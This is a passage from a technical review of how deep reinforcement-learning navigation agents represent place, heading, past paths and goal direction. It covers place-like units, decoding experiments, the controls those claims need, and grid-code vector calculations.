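Vijayabaskaran and Cheng gave the agents two sets of actions. With the egocentric set, an agent can step forward or turn 60 degrees left or right. With the allocentric set, it can step in any of six compass directions, whichever way it is facing, or turn on the spot to face any of them. Agents with access to both sets came to use mostly allocentric actions for guidance and mostly egocentric ones for aiming. In the more informative experiment, each agent had only one set.

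To classify the 50 units, the experimenters recorded their activity at every point of a 25 by 25 grid, with the agent facing each of six directions. A unit counted as place-like if it was active in less than half the room and the centre of its active region stayed in the same place (to within 5% of the room's size) whichever way the agent faced. It counted as an egocentric vector unit if the active region kept a fixed distance and direction relative to the way the agent was facing. Such a unit might respond whenever the cylinder is a metre ahead and to the left. The limit of half the room is lenient, but the contrast between the conditions is large:

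| Task | Allocentric actions | Egocentric actions |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance (fixed, unmarked goal) | Many place-like units, clustered towards the goal | No place-like units |
| Aiming (visible, moving cue) | Few place-like units, and far fewer egocentric vector units than with egocentric actions | Mostly egocentric vector units |

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng explain the top left cell by the information required to choose an action. If the goal is due north of the agent, "step north" is the best action whichever way the agent is facing. The action values therefore depend only on place, and units that ignore heading supply the right information. The same reasoning explains the top right cell. "Step forward" is the best action if the agent faces north and a bad one if it faces south, so a unit that responds identically in both cases is little help in choosing the action.

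An allocentric action set also leaves part of the navigation problem unsolved, because to carry out "step north", a robot or an animal has to know which way it is facing and work out how far to turn. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng acknowledge that a downstream system would have to do this conversion. Most navigation agents have no such system. The water-maze agent and the PointGoal agents choose between turning and moving forward, so this experiment suggests that they should have few place-like units close to their outputs. It is weaker evidence about their recurrent layers, which may need to keep track of position through many turns.

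A recurrent layer can also combine information about place and landmarks. *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* sorted the recurrent units of a reinforcement learning agent by how they responded across environments. Of these units, 22.9% responded to the same region wherever the landmarks were, 6.4% responded next to a landmark wherever it was, and 65.8% depended on both region and landmarks. Many units in the first group were most active near the edges of the environment, so they may respond to walls more than to place.

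Place-like units were associated with better performance in new situations. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng trained guidance agents on 80% of the possible starting positions and tested them on the rest. Agents with egocentric actions had learned about as fast as the others, but they did worse from the new starting positions, and the gap grew in rooms 4 and 5.5 metres wide. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng suspect that these agents had memorised what to do for particular views. However, the comparison doesn't show that place-like units caused the better performance, because the two groups of agents also had different actions to choose from. Dropout provides a little more evidence for a link between the units and generalisation. Higher rates, which push a network towards more general solutions, increased the number of place-like units in guidance, up to a rate of 50%.

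### How much of the code comes from reward?

Liu and Borisyuk looked for spatial units in the first layer of their water-maze agent's actor branch, just after the GRU. They did not count place-like units. Instead they gave each unit a graded score based on its heatmap. Let $\tilde a_i$ be the unit's activity at grid point $i$, minus its average over the arena, and let $d_{ij}$ be the distance between points $i$ and $j$. For all pairs of points where activity is above average, they computed

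$$S_+ = \sum_{i,j} e^{-d_{ij}/50}\,\tilde a_i \tilde a_j$$

They computed $S_-$ in the same way for points below average, then divided $S_+ + S_-$ by $\sum_i \tilde a_i^2$. The score is high if active points lie close together in one block and inactive points in another. For heading, they used the length of the average vector.

Their main question was whether auxiliary tasks, which an agent learns alongside the reward task, improve navigation. In some of these tasks, the network predicts a category, such as which quarter of the arena the agent is in, which wall it is facing, or whether a left or a right turn is the shorter way to face north. In others, the network predicts a number, such as the distance to the platform. The simulator supplies the correct answers for both types during training. The remaining tasks have no labels and only add small rewards for being close to the platform or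 for entering parts of the arena not yet visited in that episode.

The codes for position and heading were clearest in agents trained with labels for them, much the same supervised method that produced grid-like units in path-integration networks. Among agents with category tasks, those that had to name their quarter of the arena had the highest spatial scores. Tasks about heading gave the highest heading scores, while extra rewards did not improve those scores. Agents trained only on the platform reward had some of the least coherent heatmaps in the study.

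Category tasks also slowed the agents' early learning but improved their final performance. They nearly eliminated the agents' habit of circling the arena until they found the platform. Late in training, agents with higher heading scores tended to take more direct routes to the platform. The relationship was weaker for spatial scores. Liu and Borisyuk point out that the platform is always in the south-east corner, so an agent gains more from knowing which way south-east is than from knowing its own exact position.

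This correlation is hard to interpret because the scores come from each agent's own journeys. An agent that keeps to one circuit always faces the same way at a given spot. A unit that responds only to heading would be active along one stretch of the circuit, and its heatmap would show a compact patch like that of a place-like unit. Agents with different strategies can therefore get different scores even if their units respond to the same things. Moving every agent along the same set of paths would remove the problem.

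Xu and Barak (2020), in *Implementing Inductive Bias for Different Navigation Tasks through Diverse RNN Attractors*, deliberately separated supervised learning from reward. Their agent can move in the four compass directions in a square room of 15 by 15 cells. A recurrent network of 512 units receives the contents of the eight cells around the agent, the agent's last action, and a signal indicating which of two locations holds the reward.

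In the pretraining stage, the agent moved at random through rooms of various sizes without reward. Supervised training shaped the recurrent weights so that some networks could output the agent's position (PosNets) and others could output the last wall it had encountered (MemNets). A third group, the RandNets, kept their random weights. In the next stage, reward adjusted only the weights from the recurrent network to the action values, so it could not change how the agent's memory worked.

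Xu and Barak looked for attractors, patterns of activity that a network settles into and tends to stay in, and did not classify single units either. They recorded hidden states as the agent moved around, then let the network keep running with the average of all four actions as its input. A typical PosNet's activity settled onto smooth sheets, roughly one for each wall the agent might have met last, and neighbouring points on a sheet represented neighbouring positions. A MemNet's activity settled at four separate points, one per wall. The RandNet had no such structure.

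The table gives the scores of the three networks analysed in most detail. A score near 1 means a nearly optimal route, and a trial scores −1 if the agent fails to find the reward within 120 steps.

| Network | Attractors | Plain room | Barrier in a random place | Room stretched in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PosNet | Continuous sheets | 0.91 | 0.73 | −0.36 |
| MemNet | Four points | 0.79 | −0.94 | 0.48 |
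| RandNet | None | 0.89 | −0.15 | 0.26 |

A code for position helps an agent get around a barrier, because the reward stays at the same coordinates. It hurts performance when the room changes size, because the reward's coordinates change too. A MemNet can handle a stretched room with a chain of rules such as "after meeting this wall, go that way". Xu and Barak joined a PosNet to a MemNet and trained another layer to choose between them. The combined network scored 0.76 with the barrier and 0.62 in the stretched room.

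The RandNet scored 0.89 in the plain room, which shows that an agent can learn to reach its goal almost as well with random recurrent weights as with a trained code for position. Success at a simple task in other studies is therefore no evidence that the agent has such a code. The result depends on the scale of the random weights, and the six RandNets scored between 0.51 and 0.91.

Xu and Barak also trained networks end to end with reward. These networks needed more experience to reach optimal performance in the plain room, and they failed in the stretched rooms. Training on one task also helped them learn another less than pretraining did. As in the water-maze results, the memory learned from reward can be good enough for the task at hand, but it is less obviously about space than the memory learned from labels.

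### Tracking distance without landmarks

An agent that can see distinctive walls may never have to track its own position. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, used a task that requires the agent to do so. The agent moves along a track 200 units long, whose first and last 30 units are a "black box" where a trial begins and ends. It earns a reward if it stops between positions 95 and 105, and receives a small penalty for needless stops. At each step it can stop or go, and if it goes, the simulator draws its speed at random from a fixed distribution.

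The agent receives four numbers: its speed, whether it is in the black box, whether it has just received a reward, and a cue that switches on in the reward zone. On half the trials the cue stays off. The main agent has a recurrent network of 512 units, without the gates of an LSTM or GRU, and learns through actor-critic training with no position labels.

The agent learned to stop in the right zone with or without the cue, so it was not simply reacting to the cue. It might still have been counting time steps instead of tracking distance, so Hawes and Nolan halved or doubled the speeds after training. The centre of the reward zone is at position 100, 70 units beyond the exit of the black box. An agent that counted steps from the exit would stop near position 65 at half speed and near 170 at double speed. The agent kept stopping close to the reward zone at both speeds, which means it had learned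 path integration from reward.

The agent did not need place-like units to track its location. The units most involved in tracking location had activity that ramped up or down along the track towards the reward zone, each with its own slope and starting point, and individual units typically responded to a mixture of location and speed. On a linear track, a ramp is enough to mark how far the agent has come. Because there was a single fixed reward zone, a ramp also marks how far the agent still has to go, so the experiment can't show which distance the ramps represent.

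Hawes and Nolan also showed that the agent uses this code. The first two principal components of the network's activity (the weighted sums of the units' activities that capture the most variation) were enough to decode location. When they held both components at values typical of places far from the reward zone, the agent did not stop anywhere on the track. When they held them at values typical of the zone or the stretch just before it, the agent stopped all along the track. Even on cued trials, the cue led to a stop only if both components were held close to their values in the zone.

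The next question was which connections do the work. The recurrent weights form a matrix $W$ with 512 rows and columns, and any such matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts, called modes:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{512} s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each mode computes a weighted sum of the units' activities, with weights $v_i$, and feeds it back to the network as a fixed pattern $u_i$, scaled by the strength $s_i$. The modes come in order of strength, and keeping only the first $k$ gives the network simpler, "low-rank" connections.

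The two strongest modes carried the location signal and almost no information about speed. The first five modes were enough for over 75% of the reward at the speeds used in training, but reaching over 99% required at least 224. At half speed the weaker modes mattered more, and a network with 128 modes received no reward on trials without the cue. To find out what the weaker modes do, Hawes and Nolan changed the speed for a single step. This caused an error in the location signal in the two strongest modes, which the full network corrected at the next step. A network reduced to two modes just before that step did not. Many weak connections together seem to keep the location signal accurate.

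A second agent had to find reward zones in a two-dimensional maze by moving in compass directions. It earned all available rewards with 64 modes, but its routes were less efficient and its location was harder to decode than with the full set of modes.

Hawes and Nolan checked their results on the track by training 162 models, covering 54 designs with three random starts each. The designs varied in the number of recurrent units (64, 256 or 512), the number of other layers and the units' response function. About half of the models learned the task. The successful ones had similar low-dimensional codes for location, and in 92 of them, clamping the principal components had similar effects. This is good evidence that the location code does not depend on one design. The experiments that removed connectivity modes used only the main track agent and the maze agent, so whether most of these designs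 need high-rank connections remains open.

### Which results survive the comparison with untrained networks?

In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love found place-like and heading units in vision networks that had never learned to navigate, and could decode position even from networks with random weights. If images alone can produce such units, finding them in a trained agent shows very little about what the agent has learned.

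Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007) had already given a reason to expect this in *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*. They trained a network on what a simulated animal would see, without reward or labels. The network learned features of the images that change slowly over time, and a final step made its activity sparse. Whether it developed place-like or heading units depended only on how the animal moved. For example, if the animal looks around a lot but hardly changes its position, position changes slowly compared with heading, so the network develops place-like units.

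Among the studies with visual input, the comparison between action sets is the most convincing. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng used the same room, type of image and 50-unit layer, yet in the guidance task place-like units appeared with one action set and not the other. These units also emerged slowly during training. Images alone can't explain these results. The way the agents moved might explain part of them, since an agent with allocentric actions can go sideways without turning and so sees a different sequence of images. Training a network without reward on the images from each agent's journeys would test this.

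Vijayabaskaran and Cheng also added noise to units in the guidance agent with allocentric actions. Disturbing place-like units harmed navigation more than disturbing other types, whether one at a time or all together. This is compatible with the finding by Luo, Mok and Love that position could still be decoded after removing the most strongly tuned units. The remaining units held enough information to decode position, but an agent has fixed output weights and can't switch to those units when the ones it relies on fail. In aiming, noise in a single unit of any type was catastrophic, so the egocentric vector units had no special role there.

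The water-maze correlations are weaker evidence. They show that labels for position and heading sharpen the corresponding codes, which is unsurprising, but they don't show whether reward alone adds anything to what the sight lines already provide. Xu and Barak's untrained RandNets support the objection in the plain room. They limit it in the room with the barrier, where the PosNet did far better, though that improvement came from supervised training.

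The objection applies least to Hawes and Nolan's track agent, because it receives no images. On uncued trials, its input between the black box and the reward zone does not depend on its location. A random recurrent network might still retain a trace of recent speeds, but the agent failed to learn the task when the experimenters trained only the output weights. It also failed when they trained only the input weights or only the recurrent weights. This control is weaker than trying to decode location from an untrained network, because about half the models failed even when all the weights could change. Still, it makes this agent the best evidence that reward alone can create a code for location, though the code consisted of ramping activity rather than place-like units.

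None of these studies has a comparable result for heading. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng found units that depended on heading or on a particular view in all four combinations of task and action set, as expected if the images were enough to produce them. In the water maze, heading scores rose mainly when training included heading labels, and Hawes and Nolan's maze agent received its heading as an input.

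## What can be read from an agent's memory about where it is and has been?

In many trained agents, a decoder can recover the agent's current position from the hidden state. This is often unsurprising, because some of these agents receive their position as an input and others learned to report it during training. Decoding is more informative when it recovers something the agent had to infer and remember, such as whether it has just hit a wall or where it was a hundred steps ago.

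### Position in visual mazes

In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained agents to find goals in 3D mazes from first-person colour images. Each time an agent reaches the goal, it reappears at a random spot and has to find the goal again. The walls never move, but in some mazes the goal moves between episodes.

To decode position, the experimenters divided each maze into cells and fitted a linear classifier to the activity $h$ of the agent's last hidden layer:

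$$P(\text{cell } i \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_i\cdot h+b_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot h+b_j}}$$

The table shows how often the most probable cell was the right one for three of their agents. The first has no memory, and the second has one LSTM layer. The third has two LSTM layers, receives its own velocity, last action and last reward, and learns to predict scene depth alongside the reward task.

| Maze | Cells | No memory | One LSTM | Two LSTMs, extra inputs and depth task |
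|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fixed goal | 50 | 64.3% | 88.6% | 95.4% |
| Large, fixed goal | 135 | 55.6% | 80.4% | 94.0% |
| Small, moving goal | 50 | 51.8% | 51.1% | 85.5% |
| Large, moving goal | 135 | 30.0% | 33.4% | 72.4% |
| I-shaped, moving goal | 77 | 42.2% | 87.8% | 62.3% |

Position could be decoded from the memoryless agent with 64.3% accuracy in a small maze, where guessing would be right 2% of the time. That agent can only recognise the current view, and Mirowski and colleagues suggest that its weights store where each view occurs. An accuracy of 64% from an agent with memory would therefore not show that it tracks its position over time. An LSTM does not guarantee such tracking. In the two rectangular mazes with moving goals, position was about as hard to decode from the agent with a single LSTM as from the memoryless agent.

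The third agent's results are better evidence that memory helps. When the agent reappears somewhere new, the decoder's probabilities spread over many cells, then narrow to the right one as the agent sees more of the maze. The agent was not trained to predict its position. But it differs from the second agent in its inputs, number of layers and extra task, so we can't tell from the table which of these caused the difference in results.

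In the I-shaped maze, position was harder to decode from the agent that navigated better. The third agent scored 269 points per episode with a decoding accuracy of 62.3%, while the single-LSTM agent scored 203 with 87.8%. Opposite branches of this maze look almost identical, and reaching diagonally opposite arms takes the same sequence of moves. Mirowski and colleagues propose that the policy therefore doesn't need to distinguish them. In a similar two-layer agent, activity in the upper LSTM formed two main clusters for the four goal locations, with diagonally opposite arms grouped together. The decoder also read only the upper layer, so the lower one may have held the missing information. Decoding accuracy can therefore understate how much position information the whole agent holds, and it can reflect information that navigation doesn't require.

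Some of these agents also learned to detect whether they had been somewhere before. During training, the simulator labelled a step as a revisit if the agent had moved well away from an earlier position and then come back close to it. In the large maze with a moving goal, one agent reached an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 would mean no missed revisits and no false alarms. Many of the false alarms came a few squares away from a true revisit. This shows that a recurrent agent can hold a usable record of its path, though this one was trained to do so with labels.

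### What the blind agents had to work out

The blind PointGoal agents of Wijmans and colleagues receive the goal's coordinates and their own position at every step, so decoding either from their memory proves little. They also receive their last action and, within half a metre of the goal, a signal of how close it is. Decoding the layout of the house would be more informative, because the agents can discover a wall only by walking into it.

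The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of 1,008 test episodes in 18 new houses. Their path efficiency averaged 62.9%, on a measure that scores each episode as

$$S\,\frac{d}{\max(d,\,l)}$$

where $S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $d$ is the length of the shortest route and $l$ is the length of the agent's route. If the shortest route is 10 metres and the agent successfully takes one of 16 metres, it scores 62.5%. For comparison, the experimenters programmed a simple rule that heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it meets until it can go on. Even with perfect advice on whether to follow each wall left or right, this rule averaged only 46%. An agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of houses, had about the same success rate as the blind agents but an efficiency of 83%.

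To find out how much memory the blind agents use, the experimenters rebuilt the hidden state at every step from only the last $k$ observations. Performance rose until $k$ was about 1,000, which is half the maximum episode length and an average of 89 metres of travel. That figure may overstate how much memory the task requires, because the agents were trained with unlimited memory and then tested with truncated memory. Agents trained from the start with a given limit did better than those that had it imposed afterwards. But even with the longest limit used in training, 256 steps, agents did worse than those with unlimited memory, so the task does seem to require a long memory, though how long is uncertain.

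Long memory matters because each house is new to the agent. When the experimenters trained a blind agent in a single house with a fixed coordinate system, it learned nearly shortest routes, which its weights could store, but it failed every episode in other houses.

The agents have no collision sensor, so they had to infer when they had collided. A linear classifier detected collisions from the agents' memory with 98% accuracy. Wijmans and colleagues refitted it with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, then kept the ten units, out of 3,072, with the largest weights. These ten were enough for 96% accuracy. A two-dimensional plot of their activity showed four clusters: one for collisions, one for unobstructed forward steps and two for turns.

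To detect a collision, the agent must compare its position with the one a step earlier, which is no longer in the input. A weighted sum of the two positions is not enough, because unobstructed steps north and south shift it in opposite directions and a collision falls in between. The network must therefore combine the positions nonlinearly before a linear classifier can succeed. An untrained LSTM is also nonlinear, but Wijmans and colleagues compared the 98% only with guessing. The concentration in ten units suggests a learned detector, but a comparison with an untrained network would show how much training contributed.

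### Past positions and forgotten detours

The same memory holds a record of the agent's path. For each number of steps back, up to 256, Wijmans and colleagues fitted a decoder, a small three-layer network, to predict from the memory the displacement between the agent's current position and its earlier one. They tested the decoders in houses new to both the agent and the decoders. At 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for a decoder that received the memory from a different journey.

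This baseline shows how well the decoder can do from general patterns in how such agents move, but it removes the current inputs along with the memory, and those inputs also contain information about the past. An agent now 12 metres east of its starting point has probably come from the west, and a decoder could learn this without any record of the path. Fitting a decoder to only the current position, heading and goal would show how much of the improvement from 3.2 metres to 1.0 is due to memory.

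Past positions were harder to predict from the agent's memory when they lay on a detour, defined as a stretch of path that roughly forms a loop. The experimenters marked detours by hand in 216 episodes. About 62% of the episodes contained at least one, and detours averaged 101 steps. A decoder that drew the whole path on a map was also less confident about the detours. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets detours and keeps what is relevant to reaching its goal. When they transplanted an agent's final memory into a second agent, the second agent also tended to skip the first one's detours (see "Does changing these codes change where the agent goes?").

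The decoder's training could also explain the decoding result, and this is hard to rule out. The decoder learns from many journeys, most of which lead roughly towards the goal, so it will make larger errors on an unusual stretch of path even if the memory records every stretch equally well. The error measure may add to the effect. Wijmans and colleagues divided each error by the distance between the past and current positions, and a loop brings the agent back close to where it was. An error of 1 metre counts as 0.2 if the agent is now 5 metres away, but as 0.5 if it is only 2 metres away. The transplant result doesn't depend on a decoder, which makes real forgetting more likely.

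If the agent does forget detours, its goal may not be the reason. A dead end is useless for most later journeys through the same rooms, so an agent could discard it regardless of the goal. To test whether the goal matters, an experimenter could move the agent along one recorded path twice, changing only the goal coordinates in its input. If the goal shapes what the agent remembers, a side room should be easier to decode from its memory when the goal lies beyond that room.

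### Maps with and without sight

The occupancy maps decoded from the blind agents' final memory overlapped with the true maps by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% for an untrained network. The decoder had to predict only the area within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. The houses were new to both agent and decoder, so neither could have memorised their layouts.

Training therefore made the memory more informative about the layout, but this doesn't establish that the memory contains a map separate from the record of the path. Everywhere the agent has walked is open floor, so a decoder that can recover past positions can draw a good part of the map by marking the path and a corridor's width around it. A decoder given only the true path would show how much of the layout can be inferred from it. If a decoder given the memory drew a better map, the memory would have to contain something more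 than the path, such as where the agent hit a wall.

The evidence for maps in sighted agents was inconclusive. Wijmans and colleagues repeated the analysis on an agent with a depth camera, and this time the untrained network had a higher overlap than the trained agent, 42.9% to 40.1%. On a second measure, the average of the accuracies for open and blocked areas, the trained agent scored higher, 61.8% to 53.1%. The measures can disagree because a decoder can score relatively well on overlap by marking too much as open. For example, if 43% of the area were open floor, a decoder that marked everything as open would have an overlap of 43% but an average accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing.

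Wijmans and colleagues conjecture that agents build maps only when the task has no easier solution. An agent with a camera can see the next doorway and doesn't have to remember it. They add that a sighted agent might still keep a sparser record that their decoder could not find, such as which places connect to each other. The conjecture is plausible and fits the memoryless agent's performance in the visual mazes, but the sighted and blind agents also had different networks and training data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of sight.

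Later work is more positive about sighted agents. Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, report that the memory of agents controlling a real robot contains elements of the scene's structure and of the area explored. However, *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes efficient spatial mapping as a particular challenge for networks that have to learn it implicitly.

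Memory is more useful to an agent that sees very little. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Jin and Jia (2025) trained a GRU agent that sees only the 3 by 3 cells around it in 10 by 10 mazes. After it reaches the goal, it returns to the start with its hidden state intact and tries again. In 10,000 new mazes, it reached the goal 96% of the time and its routes became shorter with repeated attempts, so its memory must carry useful information from one attempt to the next.

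Jin and Jia turned each path into a small blurred image and looked for patterns shared by the images and the agents' hidden states. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sum of pixels and the weighted sum of hidden units that correlate most strongly, then repeats the search for further pairs. The first ten pairs each had a correlation above 0.8. This is good evidence that the hidden state varies with the route, but weaker evidence that it represents distances and directions. Much of the data came from agents repeating a stable loop through the maze, and a hidden state that encoded only the next few moves would also differ from one loop to another.

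Objects are also easier to decode than layout in a grid-world agent built on a language model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), decoders placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions on average, even in 15-by-15 grids, but could not recover the walls in detail. The decoders also labelled several neighbouring cells as the agent or the goal, which made it easy to include the right one. Their high recall of 72% to 100% is therefore weak evidence of precision.

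### Position in the foraging agents

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied agents with no fixed goal. Each episode takes place on a 96 by 96 grid with a new layout, and the agent sees only 9 by 11 cells at a time. It has to find water and animals to eat, sleep when tired and avoid predators. Food patches run out for a while, so a successful agent has to leave them and come back. The agent's network has a 512-unit GRU.

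Simmons-Edler and colleagues analysed 7,978 decisions about which patch to revisit and found that agents preferred patches they had visited recently and where they had seen more animals. The agents also avoided patches where they had met more predators, but this effect was much smaller. The statistical model did not include distance, so the preference for recent patches could partly be a preference for near ones.

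For each time offset, Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a ridge regression decoder to predict the displacement between the agent's current position and its position that many steps earlier or later. The predictions were better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future in allocentric coordinates, but were at chance in egocentric coordinates. The researchers infer that the agents encode position relative to their starting point rather than their own bodies.

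Two features of the design weaken this inference. First, the agents were trained to output their position relative to the start, with the correct answer supplied at every step. When the experimenters removed this auxiliary task, decoding accuracy fell to chance. The allocentric code therefore came from the position labels, as it did in the water-maze agents that had to output which quarter of the arena they were in. The code may still be useful, since agents without the auxiliary task did worse in large arenas, though not in small ones.

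The second is that the decoder was linear, and a weighted sum can't convert an allocentric displacement into an egocentric one. If an agent's memory held both its allocentric displacement and its heading, it would contain enough information to work out egocentric directions, but the decoder would still fail. The chance result shows that egocentric displacement is not linearly encoded in the hidden state, but it doesn't show whether the agent can compute it when choosing an action. This distinction matters when decoding the direction to a goal (see "How does an agent work out the direction to a remembered goal?").

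### Does a readable future position show a plan?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret the decoding of future positions as evidence of planning. But future positions can also be predictable for simpler reasons. For example, an agent walking north will probably be further north in ten steps, whether or not its network represents where it will be.

Over longer periods, the agent's current position alone is enough to predict some of its movement. Let $x_t$ be its position along one axis, relative to the start. Suppose the agent wanders around the start, so that its average position is 0, and that its positions $k$ steps apart have a correlation of $\rho$. The best linear prediction of its displacement from its current position is then

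$$\hat{x}_{t+k} - x_t = -(1-\rho)\,x_t$$

This means an agent far to the east will probably be less far east later. Predictions based on its current position account for a fraction $(1-\rho)/2$ of the variance in displacement, or 20% if $\rho = 0.6$. The same formula holds for positions $k$ steps in the past. A decoder that can read only the current position will therefore outperform a baseline that always predicts the average displacement, for both past and future.

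This may well explain part of the foraging result. The agents regularly returned to their starting point, the baseline was an average displacement, and decoding both past and future failed without the task that trained the agents to encode their current position. It probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the effect grows with the time offset while the reported accuracy is limited to 50 to 100 steps. The agent's current direction of movement could account for some of the rest.

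Decoders predicted the blind agents' positions 10 steps ahead better than chance, but their predictions over longer periods were no more accurate than the baseline. The errors were largest when the agent later had to backtrack. Wijmans and colleagues argue that this is expected, because an agent would not take a path if it knew it would have to turn back. The errors suggest that the predictions reflect where the agent is heading rather than where it will end up. But a decoder that extended the agent's current movement, or drew a line from the agent to the goal, would make the same mistakes.

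Junctions would allow a better test. If an agent often reaches the same junction from the same side, and sometimes goes left and sometimes right, its position and movement just before the turn are not enough to predict which way it will go. A decoder that can predict the turn from the hidden state several steps earlier has found information about an upcoming choice. It should also do better than a decoder fitted to the agent's recent observations and actions, in case something visible in the approach determines the turn. The limited-horizon plans that Janny and colleagues report in their robot's memory need the same comparison. Even a success would show only that the choice was already settled, not that the agent had compared possible routes before choosing one, as planning in the stronger sense requires.

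### Controls for a self-location claim

The studies above used very different comparisons, so their accuracies can't be ranked against one another.

| Decoded quantity | Compared with | Decoder | Tested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in visual mazes | An agent without memory | Linear | The maze used in training |
| Blind agents' collisions | Guessing | Linear | New houses |
| Blind agents' past positions | Memory from another journey | Multilayer | New houses |
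| Blind agents' maps | Untrained network on the same paths | Multilayer | New houses |
| Foraging agents' past and future positions | Average displacement | Linear | Last quarter of the same episodes |

Four controls together would support the claim that an agent has learned to track its position. One is an untrained network that follows the trained agent's paths. The experimenter should try several scales of random weights, since the scale greatly affected how well Xu and Barak's RandNets performed.

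Another control is a decoder fitted to the agent's inputs alone. If it does as well as a decoder fitted to the hidden state, memory has added nothing. Its inputs should be limited to the current observation or a few recent ones. An agent's position is the sum of its past movements, so a decoder given the full history could do the path integration itself, and its success would not show whether the agent does.

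The test should also use new environments, where the weights can't already store which view belongs to which place. Cell numbers have no meaning in an unfamiliar maze, so the decoder has to predict position relative to the start. The foraging study only partly met this requirement. Its arenas were new to the agent, and one decoder worked across many of them, but the study fitted and tested that decoder on data from the same episodes.

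The remaining control limits the decoder's capacity. A linear decoder can miss information that is present, so the experimenter can fit both a linear and a multilayer decoder to the trained and untrained networks and report the accuracy of each. If only the multilayer decoder succeeds, and it does so equally well on both networks, the decoder itself is probably computing the position.

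## How does an agent work out the direction to a remembered goal?

An agent can work out the direction to a remembered goal by comparing the code for its current position with the code it had when it was last at the goal. If these are grid codes, the difference between them gives both distance and direction, even if the agent has never travelled directly between the two places. Neuroscientists call this vector-based navigation, and it is one of the main uses they have proposed for grid cells.

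The best-known artificial version is the agent Banino and colleagues built around their grid network. Decoders can read the distance and direction to the goal from its activity, but the designers built the part that stores the goal code, so the agent never had to learn to remember the goal. Some of the other networks described below also receive the goal from outside, and others have to remember it.

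### Comparing two periodic codes

The 60-position corridor from the first section, with its rings of 3, 4 and 5 cells, is a simple example. A ring's phase is the number of its active cell, which equals the remainder after dividing the position by the ring's size. Suppose the agent is at position 17 and its goal is at 31.

| | Ring of 3 | Ring of 4 | Ring of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent at 17 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
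| Goal at 31 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Steps forward from agent's phase to goal's | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The differences wrap around the rings. On the ring of 3, for example, it takes two steps forward to get from phase 2 to phase 1. The only displacement between 0 and 59 with remainders of 2, 2 and 4 is 14, which is indeed 31 − 17. If the three differences are $a$, $b$ and $c$, the displacement is

$$d = (40a + 45b + 36c) \bmod 60$$

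Here the sum is 80 + 90 + 144 = 314, which leaves 14 after subtracting 300. The formula works because 40 is divisible by 4 and 5 and leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so it affects only the first ring. The weights 45 and 36 do the same for the other two.

An agent at position 2 with a goal at 16 would get the same three differences, so what a network learns about a displacement in one part of the corridor applies everywhere else. If each position had its own place cell instead, the activity of cells 17 and 31 would not indicate how far apart their positions are, and a network would have to learn each of the 3,600 pairs of current and goal positions separately. With the rings, it has to compare only 9 + 16 + 25 = 50 pairs of phases and then combine the three results.

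A goal 14 steps ahead gives the same differences as one 46 steps behind, so the agent can tell forward from backward only if the goal is fewer than 30 steps away. The calculation is also sensitive to noise. If the ring of 5 is off by one cell, so that the third difference is 3 instead of 4, the formula gives 38. This is equivalent to 22 steps backward, so the agent would go the wrong way.

*REMI* (Wang, Morris and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler method that uses modules with widely differing spacings, as in animals. Each module contributes the shortest displacement that fits its phase difference, and this displacement is never more than half the module's spacing. The agent moves by the average of these displacements and repeats the calculation. The method needs at least one module whose spacing is more than twice the distance to the goal. According to the paper's derivation, one such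 module is enough in one dimension to bring the agent closer at every step, provided each spacing is about 2.7 times the one before.

That condition seems too weak. Suppose the spacings are 30, 82 and 222 centimetres and the goal is 100 centimetres ahead:

| Distance left (cm) | 30 cm module | 82 cm module | 222 cm module | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100.0 | 10.0 | 18.0 | 100.0 | 42.7 |
| 57.3 | −2.7 | −24.7 | 57.3 | 10.0 |
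| 47.3 | −12.7 | −34.7 | 47.3 | 0.0 |

The agent gets stuck 47 centimetres from the goal because the two smaller modules point away from the goal and exactly cancel the largest. With a fourth module of 603 centimetres, it would arrive in four steps. Averaging can therefore work, but it may need more than one long-range module.

In two dimensions, each module has two phases, one along each of two lattice axes 60 degrees apart. The agent can find the displacement along each axis as in the corridor, then add the two displacements as vectors. Suppose the first axis points east and the second points 30 degrees east of north, and the displacements along them are 2 and 4 steps. The goal is then 2 + 4 × 0.5 = 4 steps east and 4 × 0.87 = 3.5 steps north, which is 5.3 steps away at 49 degrees east of north.

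This direction is allocentric, so the agent still has to subtract its heading to find out which way to turn. It also points straight at the goal, even if walls are in the way. The two codes must use the same map. If the grid code drifts between the agent's visit to the goal and its next journey, the calculated displacement will include that drift.

### The full grid-cell agent

Banino and colleagues tested their agent in a square arena 2.5 metres wide with an unmarked goal, and later in mazes with several rooms. An episode lasts 90 simulated seconds. Each time the agent reaches the goal, it earns 10 points and reappears at a random location. The goal stays in place during an episode but moves before the next one, so the agent can't store the goal's location in its weights. Distant buildings, arranged the same way in every episode, indicate direction but not distance.

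The vision module, one of the agent's three main parts, is an image-processing network that learns from labels to predict the activity of simulated place and head-direction cells. The rest of the agent receives these predictions only about 5% of the time, to imitate an animal's occasional glimpses of landmarks.

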